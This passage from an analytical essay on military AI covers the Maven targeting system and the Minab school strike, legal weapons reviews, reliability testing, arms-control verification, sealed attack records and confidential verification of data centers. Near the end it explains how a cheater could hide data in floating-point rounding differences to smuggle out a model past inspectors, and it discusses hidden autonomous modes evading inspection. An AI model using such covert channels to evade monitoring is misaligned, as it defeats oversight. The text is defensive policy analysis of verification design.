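Software like this can lead to attacks that would not otherwise have happened. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third lost an arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, recounts the survivor's claim that they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. The number of strikes that Maven's algorithms have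 aided is still classified.

### The school in Minab

The US military used Maven much more heavily in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, said AI tools helped his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance, Al-Monitor (2026) reported.

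On the first day, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. This account comes from Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a newsletter that summarizes a Bloomberg investigation. The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

Reports broadly agree that the target list still showed the site as military, years after part of it had become a school. An analyst had noticed and recorded the change, but in a system that did not pass the note on, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder. Reports disagree about the software's role. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was an unlikely cause and that the strike probably reflected human error. In July, CNN's sources said the Pentagon's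 target-development platform had contained alerts to recheck old intelligence, and that officials had ignored them for "expediency" (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). By September, officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review were listing overreliance on AI as one of several causes, though the newsletter's headline claims more.

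凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting on the review, says some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting flaws in it.

All of this comes from anonymous officials, and outsiders cannot resolve the contradictions until the Pentagon publishes its review. But nobody suggests that the missiles malfunctioned. Even a careful legal review of the Tomahawk would have found nothing wrong. Reviewers of Maven could have asked who was responsible for checking the age of the data, and they would have learned that the staff and the supplier each thought it was someone else's job.

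### What a wider review could and could not catch

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), Goussac and Liivoja suggest that lawyers avoid the argument over labels by taking a functional approach, asking what a system does and whether international law regulates that function. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, add that when AI is used in targeting, reviewers must also apply the law of targeting. That law includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive civilian harm, which reviewers usually leave to commanders.

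Widening the scope would not have solved everything. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) think that Lavender and Gospel could have passed a formal review, because the problem was less their design than how many targets they produced and how quickly. Former officials similarly told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the systems used in Iran largely did what their programmers intended, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. The campaign group Article 36, named after the provision, concludes that states should stop using AI to recommend targets until they agree on rules (Guyot and Moyes, 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*).

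That conclusion seems too quick, because a review can attach conditions to how people use a system. Buchan's example is Where's Daddy?, a system designed to find people at home. The danger to their families is therefore foreseeable, and reviewers should require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each strike. They could also set a minimum time for checking each target. An army that accepted 20 seconds would then at least have to record that figure and justify it to its own lawyers.

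### What a clean test record proves

Once an army agrees to review the drone, its lawyers need to know how often the image model will mistake a farm truck for a military truck. They cannot work this out from the model's weights, so they rely on tests.

If the drone has the same probability, p, of making this mistake in every new scene, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, the chance of 299 clean tests is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A reviewer who sees 299 clean tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For the same confidence that the rate is below some other p, the reviewer needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) clean tests, rounded up.

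| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Wrong attacks at that rate in 13,000 strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 650 |
| 1% | 299 | 130 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 13 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1 |

The last column uses the number of targets in the first 38 days of the Iran war and assumes that nobody catches the mistakes. If one test fails, ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 473 tests instead of 299.

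These numbers are valid only if the tests are independent, which is easy to get wrong. Three thousand frames of the same ten trucks on one afternoon count as closer to ten tests than three thousand. And if engineers correct a failure and rerun the same scenes, the second run mainly shows that the model now handles scenes it has already seen.

The larger problem is that the calculation covers only the conditions the army tested. Suppose the 299 tests took place in clear weather, where the failure rate is 1%, but the rate in fog is 30% and one attack in five happens in fog. The overall failure rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30%, or 6.8%, even though the system passed every test. Weather does have effects of this size. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at identifying objects at about 60% overall and below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.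 Human analysts scored 84%. Newer models are probably better, but a reviewer should still worry about the gap between good and bad conditions.

The share of the image model's marks that are wrong also depends on the mix of vehicles, for the same reason that most of the people flagged by the courier model were innocent. Suppose the model finds every army truck and wrongly marks one farm truck in a hundred. In a test with 500 of each, about 1% of its marks are wrong. In a farming district with ten army trucks and 1,000 farm trucks, half are wrong.

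Buchan warns that good test results without a sound technical explanation may be "more luck than judgement". Luck is unlikely to explain 299 clean independent tests, but the model may have succeeded for a reason that will not last. If all the army trucks in the tests were on roads and all the farm trucks in fields, the model may have learned to recognize roads. It would then mistake a farm truck on a road for an army truck, and an enemy who guessed the weakness could exploit it. Buchan mentions the possibility of altering a school bus so that a system takes it for a military transport.

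More testing helps up to a point. Simulators can produce thousands of scenes cheaply, but Assaad and Dorsey argue that no dataset captures a battlefield completely, and the results of a simulated test depend partly on how accurate the simulator is. The supplier may have useful performance data, but contracts can prevent the reviewer from seeing it.

The other remedy is to approve the drone only for the conditions in which the army tested it. For less predictable systems, Buchan suggests that reviewers could allow only defensive use or require direct human control throughout. A list of conditions works for things a soldier can see, such as fog, but not for a model of truck that was missing from the training pictures, because nobody in the field knows what was in them.

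### Systems that change after approval

An approval covers one version of a system, and AI systems rarely stay the same for long. The army may retrain the image model on new pictures, or the company may send an update. Some systems also adjust themselves during use, which engineers call online learning.

Buchan argues that a weapon becomes "new" again, and needs another review, when someone materially changes it. Turning software that defends a network into software that pursues the attacker onto the attacker's own network would count, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Militaries already apply a similar test to cyber weapons, as Vestner and Borgesano explain in a later Lieber Institute article, also called *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025). Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, a cyber weapon should be reviewed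 again after "significant changes" but not after minor ones that don't change its operational effects.

The test is harder to apply to a neural network. A programmer who edits a cyber weapon can list the lines that changed, but retraining can shift almost every weight in the image model slightly, and the size of the shift is a poor predictor of its effect. The new version may be better on average but worse at recognizing ambulances. The only reliable way to learn whether the change was minor is to repeat the tests, which is most of the work of a new review.

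People can also change a system without touching the model. Maven began in 2017 as a tool for sorting drone video, and its operators later started to use it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it calls for a fresh review, since lawyers who approve a tool for one job have not approved it for another. The changes have continued:

- Claude became part of the system in late 2024, Klare reports.
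- Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*.
- A tool that uses software agents aims to give commanders new target options "within seconds", as Tucker (2026), in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, describes.
- After Minab, Central Command tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*.

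The last of these is a sensible response to the strike, but it also gives the software a safety role in which a mistake could be as serious as one in finding targets.

Cyber weapons may show how to review AI faster. Specialists often have to adapt a cyber tool to one target and change it again during the operation, so Germany reviews such tools as part of planning the operation. Vestner and Borgesano suggest that this could work for AI. It would work well for deciding whether the drone's approval covers tomorrow's weather and terrain. It would be a poor substitute for the main review, because a cyber tool usually serves a single operation, whereas the image model might support thousands of attacks, and a lawyer at headquarters cannot run 2,995 tests in a morning. The same difficulty arises where units modify weapons near the front. In April 2026 the ICRC convened an expert exchange in Kyiv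 on how to review weapons in these decentralized conditions, according to HLS PILAC, a research program at Harvard Law School.

#### Repeated reviews and their legal limit

Many lawyers and engineers propose repeating the review at intervals while a weapon is in service, particularly if it learns in the field. Under Australia's official guide, reviews of autonomous weapons already continue after the weapons enter service. Buchan argues that the law does not require continuous review, and would repeat the review only after a material change.

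Relying on later reviews also raises a legal objection, because Article 36 is meant to stop an unlawful weapon before it reaches the battlefield. If the drone learns something in March and lawyers examine it in April, the drone may have attacked for a month in a way that nobody had reviewed.

Repeated reviews can satisfy the article only if each one covers both what the drone does now and whatever it could reasonably learn before the next review. That is possible only if the designers restrict what the drone can learn. It might be allowed to learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving truck, since this improves its accuracy without adding legal risk. It must not be able to learn to attack closer to civilians than the reviewers assumed, even if doing so would destroy more targets. Human lawyers would first have to approve any learning that increased the danger to civilians or created a new kind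 of danger.

Engineers can rarely guarantee strict limits on how a large neural network changes as it learns. Fifty drones that learn separately become fifty slightly different weapons, and reviewers would need access to each of them during a war. Sara Bazoobandi of the German research institute GIGA (2026) argues that online learning makes a review before deployment meaningless, and wants a treaty to ban such learning in autonomous weapons. A ban goes too far for systems whose designers can strictly limit the learning, but it is a reasonable default for the rest.

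A simpler alternative to learning in the field is for engineers to retrain the model at home on what the drones record. The army then tests the new version and installs it on every drone at once. This delays updates, which matters if the enemy changes its camouflage every week. Testing a new version each month to the 0.1% standard takes about 100 independent tests a day.

Frequent reviews also weaken the statistical evidence unless someone counts the attempts. A version with a failure rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing all 299 tests. If the company submits twelve such versions in a year, the chance that at least one passes is about 46%. Reviewers therefore need new test scenes each time and a record of every version that failed.

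### Whether a reliable system must also explain itself

Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a weapon would break the law. It does not mention explanations, and one view is that measured reliability is enough. Doctors could see what aspirin did, and they prescribed it for some 70 years before anyone discovered how it works. On this view, a commander who knows that the drone errs once in a thousand attacks under stated conditions has what the law requires. Insisting on an explanation could even lead to more deaths, if it made the army choose a simpler model that hits more farm trucks.

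Goussac and Liivoja take the opposing view, writing that missing explanations can make it difficult, if not impossible, to assess a system's reliability and foresee the consequences of using it. Bazoobandi adds that predictability helps until something unexpected happens, and that an operator who cannot tell why a drone has chosen a vehicle cannot tell whether to stop it. Assaad and Dorsey consider models that nobody can question about their reasoning "ill-suited" to military decisions.

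Separating the reviewer's needs from the operator's resolves part of this disagreement. The reviewer needs to predict how the drone will behave, and tests can show that for the conditions they cover. An explanation is valuable because it might justify predictions about other conditions. If engineers could show that the model identifies army trucks by their chassis and not by the road, a reviewer could reasonably expect it to work in a valley where it had not been tested. Without such an explanation, the approval should cover only the tested conditions. The law probably does not require explainability itself, but an army that cannot explain its system has to accept a narrower approval.

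For the operator, what matters is whether explanations actually help people catch an AI system's mistakes. The recent evidence is discouraging.

In a 2025 experiment, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with help from a language model. They varied whether the model's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it cited sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. Mark Steyvers and colleagues found, also in 2025, that people overestimated the accuracy of a language model's answers when they saw its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect how confident the model was, people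 became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Neither experiment involved soldiers, drone video or the pressure of an operation, so the results may not carry over directly. The closest work on lethal decisions had similar results, though it did not test explanations. In 2024 Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people in a simulation to identify targets as enemies or civilians and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, people changed their minds in most cases, and their accuracy dropped substantially.

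These results weaken the argument that an explanation on the screen keeps the operator in control. A fluent explanation can make a wrong label more convincing, and some heat maps have little to do with how the model works. In Kim's experiment, information that people could check helped. For a targeting system, that could be the date of the newest image of the site, the source of the claim that it is military, and any record that contradicts it. These details don't explain how the model reasons, but a reviewer at Central Command who saw that the latest check was years old would have had a reason to pause over the school in Minab.

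Even a warning helps only if officials have the time and discipline to heed it. If CNN's sources are right, the platform showed warnings and officials overrode them. International humanitarian law requires the commander to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A review can require the warning to appear and forbid a strike until a named officer has dealt with it, but it cannot make the officer think about it.

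### What a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer cannot assess a weapon from only a project office summary such as "95% accurate in testing". The reviewer needs the test results themselves, including the failures, along with where, when and in what weather each test took place and how many of the tests were independent. Without knowing the test conditions, the reviewer cannot turn a failure rate into a limit on the weapon's use.

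The reviewer also has to know where the training pictures and the targeting data came from, how old they are and who is responsible for correcting them. If the supplier will not disclose the training data, the army can partly compensate by testing more widely with its own pictures. The reviewer should still record the gap and narrow the approval accordingly.

Because so much depends on the people using the system, the reviewer should see the real procedure, from the software first flagging a possible target to the order to fire. The reviewer would learn more from watching an exercise than from reading the manual. The review should cover how many targets each analyst handles in a shift, how long each check takes and what happens when an analyst disagrees with the software.

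Finally, the reviewer needs to keep receiving information about the weapon after approving it. This should include the version number and new test results for every update, as well as the logs from real attacks. If the logs show that nine of the drone's first forty attacks took place in fog, the army is using it in conditions that its lawyers did not approve.

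## What rival states would need to check

If the army's government promised a rival state that a human would choose every target, the rival would want to see the attack logs as much as the army's lawyers do. But it would also search them for the image model's blind spots.

A rival state is the hardest audience for transparency. A legislator can rely on a cleared auditor, and an ally can rely to some extent on shared interests. A rival has no reason to believe an auditor who works for the other government, and no court will order that government to show it anything. The rival therefore needs verification, which means checking for itself that the other side is keeping an agreement, or leaving the checking to a body that both sides trust.

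### How much openness an agreement can stand

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains the difficulty of arms control with a model of two states. One may secretly arm, and the other watches and can respond by arming or going to war. An agreement would let both avoid arming and war, but it requires enough openness to make it sufficiently likely that the watching state catches any cheating. That openness must not reveal so much that the watching state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the agreement.

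The first requirement sets a minimum. Leaving out the discount that the model applies to future gains, the state that could arm will keep the agreement if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the rival notices one that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the cheating state can lose if the agreement collapses, G is what it gains from having the weapon, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

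Suppose S is 10, G is 50 and k is 1. If a secret program has a 10% chance of success in each period, the agreement holds when the rival would notice at least a third of attempts. Raising the chance of success to 20% raises that share to about seven in eight. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer watching, and installing software is quicker than building almost any weapon.

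The second requirement sets a maximum amount of inspection, because every extra inspection may also reveal where a base is weak. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no agreement is possible. Coe and Vaynman also conclude that if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. On this account, the obstacle is the other information inspectors would see, not fear of cheating alone.

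Their historical cases fit the model well. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They failed to limit aircraft and armies, partly because Britain refused the necessary inspections. The Admiralty feared that inspectors would discover how far some of its stocks of war material had dwindled. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

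Because Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, we cannot tell from them how often domestic politics or plain hostility was the main obstacle. But the mechanism matters a great deal for AI, because the severity of the problem depends on which secrets inspectors would see along with what they need to check. An inspector who examined the software of the army's drone for a hidden autonomous mode would have access to the model that an enemy would most like to copy.

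### How nuclear inspectors handled it

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated a class of American and Soviet land-based missiles. Satellites could not track these missiles reliably because mobile launchers moved them at night. The United States first proposed inspections of almost any missile site at any time, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. According to Coe and Vaynman, the talks succeeded after negotiators settled for narrower inspections. At one production site, a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones.

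Inspectors in the field had a similar problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 looked the same from outside, but the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one. Inspectors therefore measured the neutrons coming through the canister, which showed which missile was inside but revealed little about how its warheads worked.

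Later devices revealed even less. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on equipment for checking that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon. The detector's detailed measurements could have exposed the bomb's design, so a built-in computer compared them with agreed limits and displayed only a red or a green light. The host then had to trust that the machine leaked nothing, and the inspector had to trust that the host had not rigged the light. One proposed solution is to build several copies and let the inspector pick one to use and another to take apart, though no treaty has ever used equipment of this kind.

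Satellites avoided most of this because they could observe a country without its permission. In their first agreements to limit long-range missiles, in 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means of verification", which mainly meant satellites, and not to deliberately hide things from them. Coe and Vaynman argue that similar talks in 1964 had failed because satellites were not yet good enough. The INF Treaty also required the Soviet Union to open the garage roofs at SS-25 bases and park the missiles outside for satellites to photograph. The United States could request this up to six times a year.

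### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

All these methods measure something physical, and experts from both sides can repeat the measurement. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at a US national laboratory, argue that AI has no equivalent. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence about what a model will do that all experts would accept.

The army's drone would be much harder to check than a missile. A version that waits for an operator's approval and a version that attacks by itself have the same weight, shape and heat signature, and may contain the same image model. A missile that passes inspection will be the same the next day, but an overnight update could let a drone that had needed approval attack without it.

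Fujimoto and Benz list further differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which they take from an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI changes faster than diplomats negotiate. It also needs less infrastructure than nuclear weapons, though this doesn't describe the largest models well, since they take thousands of specialized chips to train.

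Civilian use also makes checking harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that the difficulty depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how thoroughly both sectors rely on it. The image model is hard to check on both counts. Nearly the same software marks tumors on hospital scans, so a rival would have to inspect it closely to learn anything, and that would also expose the secrets of the company's civilian customers.

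### Which promises a rival could check

Some military AI commitments are much harder to check than others. The table ranks five of them from easiest to hardest.

| Commitment | What a rival could check | What it could miss | Temptation to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training very large models | Chip sales, data centers, power use | Small sites, better algorithms | High |
| Bans on types of autonomous weapon | Distinctive vehicles, large field tests | An autonomous mode in ordinary software | High |
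| Human control of each attack | Records, after the event | Careless approvals, undeclared weapons | High in a fast war |
| Incident reporting | Reports of incidents it saw itself | Everything it did not see | Moderate |
| Human control of nuclear launch | Almost nothing | The whole command system | Low |

Training limits come first because large training runs need thousands of expensive chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed plan. It comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. The agreement, which the United States and China would lead, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². No one could keep more than the equivalent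 of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities.

An H100 running at half its peak speed performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them would need about two years to reach the upper threshold but only a week to reach the lower one, so the chip limit supports the ban much better than the approval rule. The plan at first gives inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this could leak sensitive information. Techniques for checking a computation without seeing its contents might reduce that risk. But inspectors would learn little about the battlefield even from a perfect check, because the army's image model very probably took far fewer than 10²² operations to train.

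A weapons ban is easy to check if the banned type looks different from everything else. A ban on all armed vehicles without a crew would be simple to check, since inspectors could see that a vehicle had no room for one. Most proposals, however, would allow remote control and prohibit only attacks that no human has decided on, and that difference is in the software. The experts who will draft an instrument on autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 will face the problem of checking software whichever legal form their text takes.

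Incident reports depend on the honesty of the state that sends them. If one of the sending state's drones strayed across a border, the neighboring state could compare the report with its own radar, but it would not know if the sender failed to report a drone that hit a farm truck at home.

Human control of nuclear launch is nearly impossible to check, because no state will let a rival inspect its launch command. Yet governments have found it one of the easiest things to promise. The United States, Britain and France did so in 2022, and Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the principle in November 2024. The formula suggests a reason. A leader gains little by handing the decision to a machine, so the right side of the formula is small or even negative, and an agreement can hold with hardly any monitoring. Leaders can sometimes be tempted to automate, however. The Soviet Union built a partly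 automatic system to retaliate if an attack killed its leaders, though it reportedly still left the final decision to officers in a bunker.

### Sealing a record of each attack

Human control of each attack ranks in the middle because of a proposal from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars who campaign for limits on military robots. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) concede that proving that software has no autonomous option is "virtually impossible", and they propose checking each attack afterwards instead.

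One method uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file. The same file always gives the same code, changing a single bit gives a different one, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code. A state can therefore hand over the hash of a record today, keep the record secret, and prove years later that it has not altered the record.

Suppose the army's drone needs an operator's approval, and a treaty requires a human decision for every attack. An attack on a truck would leave this trail:

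1. At 14:03:10 the image model marks a truck. At 14:03:22 the operator orders the attack. The console saves the video on the screen, a view of the operator's hands, the command, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander.
2. A "glass box" on the console, so called because its design is open to everyone, calculates a hash of the final seconds of this record. It stores the hash with the time of the command and sends both to the drone.
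3. A second glass box on the drone stores what it received, along with the time at which the drone began its dive, 14:03:31.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organization visit from time to time, check that nobody has tampered with the boxes, and copy the hashes and times. The army keeps the video.

Months later, a rival alleges that the drone chose the truck by itself. If the organization finds enough evidence to justify a challenge, it asks the army for the record and recalculates the hash. A match proves that nobody has changed the record since the attack, and the times show that the command came before the dive. If the army has no record, or the drone's box shows an attack without a command, the allegation becomes much more credible.

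#### Weaknesses of the sealed record

Gubrud and Altmann call this a sketch, and several parts need work. They seem to have been thinking of aircraft that fire a missile and fly home, but a loitering munition destroys its glass box when it explodes. It could transmit the contents just before impact, but an enemy jamming its radio might block the message.

A hash shows that a record is unchanged, but the record may have been false from the start. A state could stage the video or feed the console old footage. Recording that a person pressed a button also doesn't prove that the person made a decision. An officer who spent 20 seconds on each of a hundred targets would still leave a perfect record of each one. Gubrud and Altmann want a stricter standard, under which commanders must judge a target without relying on machine recognition. Armies are unlikely to accept this, because they could then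 hardly use their image models to find targets.

Opening a record can also reveal secrets. The video shows how good the army's cameras are, and the army cannot cut anything from it, because the video would then no longer match its hash. The army could instead hash the parts separately, so that it could show the operator's hands and withhold the drone's pictures. Gubrud and Altmann add that a thief who stole the organization's database would find only gibberish. That is true of the hashes, but the times stored with them would show how many attacks the army had made and when, which is useful to an enemy during a war.

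The system's most serious weakness is that it covers only weapons a state has registered. A secret stock of drones without glass boxes would leave no records to compare. A government might also bar inspectors once a war began, as it could with most arms control inspections.

### What the United States and China said in late 2026

No government has adopted anything like this, and the most prominent recent statements by the two leading AI powers are much vaguer. US and Chinese officials held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September.

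Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue in November and to set up "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". It also reports that their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) describes the AI plans in nearly identical words, but uses the administration's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither text defines an incident or requires anyone to report one.

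Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. China's account is more general. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control, and the article does not mention military decisions.

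None of these statements includes a verification procedure. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. Bessent's wording would also be hard to violate. A general who approved an offensive would have been "involved" in launching it, even if drones then chose every target. In the same interview, Bessent said humans should be involved in "any military decisions", a far stricter promise, and nothing in writing shows which version the presidents accepted.

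The incident channel could still be useful without verification. If the army's drone crossed a border by mistake, a quick call might prevent a retaliatory strike, and the other side could compare the explanation with what the drone did next. The leaders will have another chance to be more specific in mid-December, when they expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

### Whether battlefield software is beyond checking

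Skeptics argue that rivals can never verify limits on battlefield software, so only honest states would keep them. Coe and Vaynman's model supports much of this. They contrast warships, which are large and easy to tell from civilian ships, with cyber weapons, which are neither. An autonomous mode is closer to a cyber weapon, because a state can copy it to a thousand drones in an afternoon. A search thorough enough to find it would also reveal the rest of the software.

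Gubrud and Altmann reply that a check can deter cheating without being certain to catch it. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, they argue that records, inspections and ordinary intelligence gathering would together make the risk of exposure outweigh an uncertain military gain. They also say that an effective autonomous weapon needs extensive testing under full autonomous control, which is hard to hide on a large scale.

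The argument about testing was stronger in 2013, because an army can now do a good deal of testing in simulators. It could also run the autonomous mode in the background during real missions, recording which target the software would have chosen while the operator made the actual choice. After several thousand attacks, it would have excellent test data without having done anything unusual that satellites could detect.

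But fighting can produce evidence. If an army jams every radio link over a valley and enemy drones there keep finding new moving targets, the army has good reason to think that no operator is choosing the targets. This inference can be wrong, because some drones are controlled through a fiber-optic cable and others are finishing an attack that an operator ordered before the link failed. Engineers can also examine the software of drones that crash without exploding.

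Another reply is that states sometimes keep promises that nobody checks. Gubrud and Altmann point out that the bans on expanding bullets, blinding lasers and fragments invisible to X-rays have no verification, yet states regularly respect them. But these weapons offer little military advantage, so states have little reason to cheat. A drone that still works when the enemy jams its radio offers a large advantage, so states would have more reason to cheat on a ban.

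The skeptics are probably right that no inspection states would accept could prove that a drone lacks an autonomous mode. A promise about how states use their drones would be easier to check, because every attack leaves some evidence and a rival needs to catch only enough violations to deter cheating. It could catch more if states agreed to keep sealed records, and they would agree more readily if they could prove a record genuine without opening it.

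## How confidential verification would work

The sealed attack record is confidential verification applied to one weapon. Most researchers in this field work on data centers instead, because they want rival governments to be able to jointly limit very powerful AI without giving each other access to their computers.

Suppose the army's government and its rival agree that neither will train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that their large data centers will run only models on an approved list. Each must prove its compliance without handing over model weights, company code or customers' messages. The government proving its compliance is the host, and the inspectors work for the other government. In practice each government would be both host and inspector.

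### Sealing the work and sampling it

Most designs follow roughly the same steps:

1. The host declares its data centers and the number of AI chips in each. Inspectors visit, count the chips and put up cameras so that nobody can move any unnoticed.
2. While the chips run, a device calculates hashes of their work, covering which model ran, what went in and what came out. The inspectors receive the hashes immediately, and the host keeps the records themselves.
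3. Later the inspectors pick some of the hashes at random and ask for the records behind them.
4. The host feeds those records into a secure facility. Computers there recalculate the hashes, which shows whether the records are the originals. They then repeat the work, which shows whether the declared model really produced that output.
5. A program that both sides have read checks the work against the rules. The inspectors learn only the result, for example that all 300 samples complied.

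The host has to hand over the hashes before it knows which records the inspectors will pick, so it cannot alter only those. An inspector could work out the contents of a short record by hashing every likely guess and looking for a match. The host can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

If 1% of the logged work breaks the rules, 300 random samples have about a 95% chance of including at least one violation, by the same arithmetic as for a weapon's clean test record. The total number of records hardly matters, so 300 samples work about as well for ten billion records as for a million.

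| Share of logged work that breaks the rule | Chance that 300 samples catch it | Chance that 3,000 samples catch it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 26% |
| One record in a million | 0.03% | 0.3% |

Sampling therefore suits rules that a cheater must break often to gain anything. Inspectors would almost certainly catch a government that used a banned model for a tenth of a data center's work, but they would almost certainly miss a single forbidden use of an approved model.

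The 95% figure also depends on each check recognizing a violation. If the checks miss half of them, the probability falls to 78%. Whether a model is on the approved list is a factual question, but deciding whether somebody used it for a forbidden purpose takes judgment. In *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (2026), Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) suggests giving that job to "inspector agents", language models that read the records inside the facility and return a verdict. If such an agent wrongly flagged one clean record in a hundred, 300 samples from an honest host would still produce about three false alarms. Commenters on the draft objected that a cheater could hide among these false alarms until the inspectors learned to ignore them. Cankaya accepts that the two sides need an agreed way to tell faults from fraud, but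 leaves its design open.

### A facility that both sides trust

Whoever controls the computers in step 4 could copy the host's models or forge the result. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data center that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The inspectors also need to keep their tests secret there, because a test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon may contain dangerous knowledge, and a host that knew the questions in advance could train its model to pass.

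Cankaya's system overview offers an alternative that needs less mutual trust. Three small groups of computers sit inside the host's data center, cut off from the outside. The host trusts one, the inspectors trust another, and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same records and do the same work, and a result is released only if they agree. Each side has to trust only its own machines and the simple optical parts that connect the groups. A small leak remains because a machine can reveal one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer and blocking the result, so the parties would agree on how many faults to tolerate.

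A cooperative version of such a facility already works. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) reports a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on private data from more than one organization without seeing each other's data. However, they were partners who wanted the demonstration to succeed, which two rival armies would not be.

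The re-run also has to match the original. AI chips add up many rounded numbers, and the rounding errors depend on the order of the additions. That order varies with the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip handles together, so the same model can give slightly different results when run twice. If an inspector tolerates these differences, a cheater could hide messages in them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that even the best statistical checks leave room for about 0.1 bits of hidden data per token (a word or part of one). In a data center with 200,000 chips running at full capacity, this adds up to 40 million bits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

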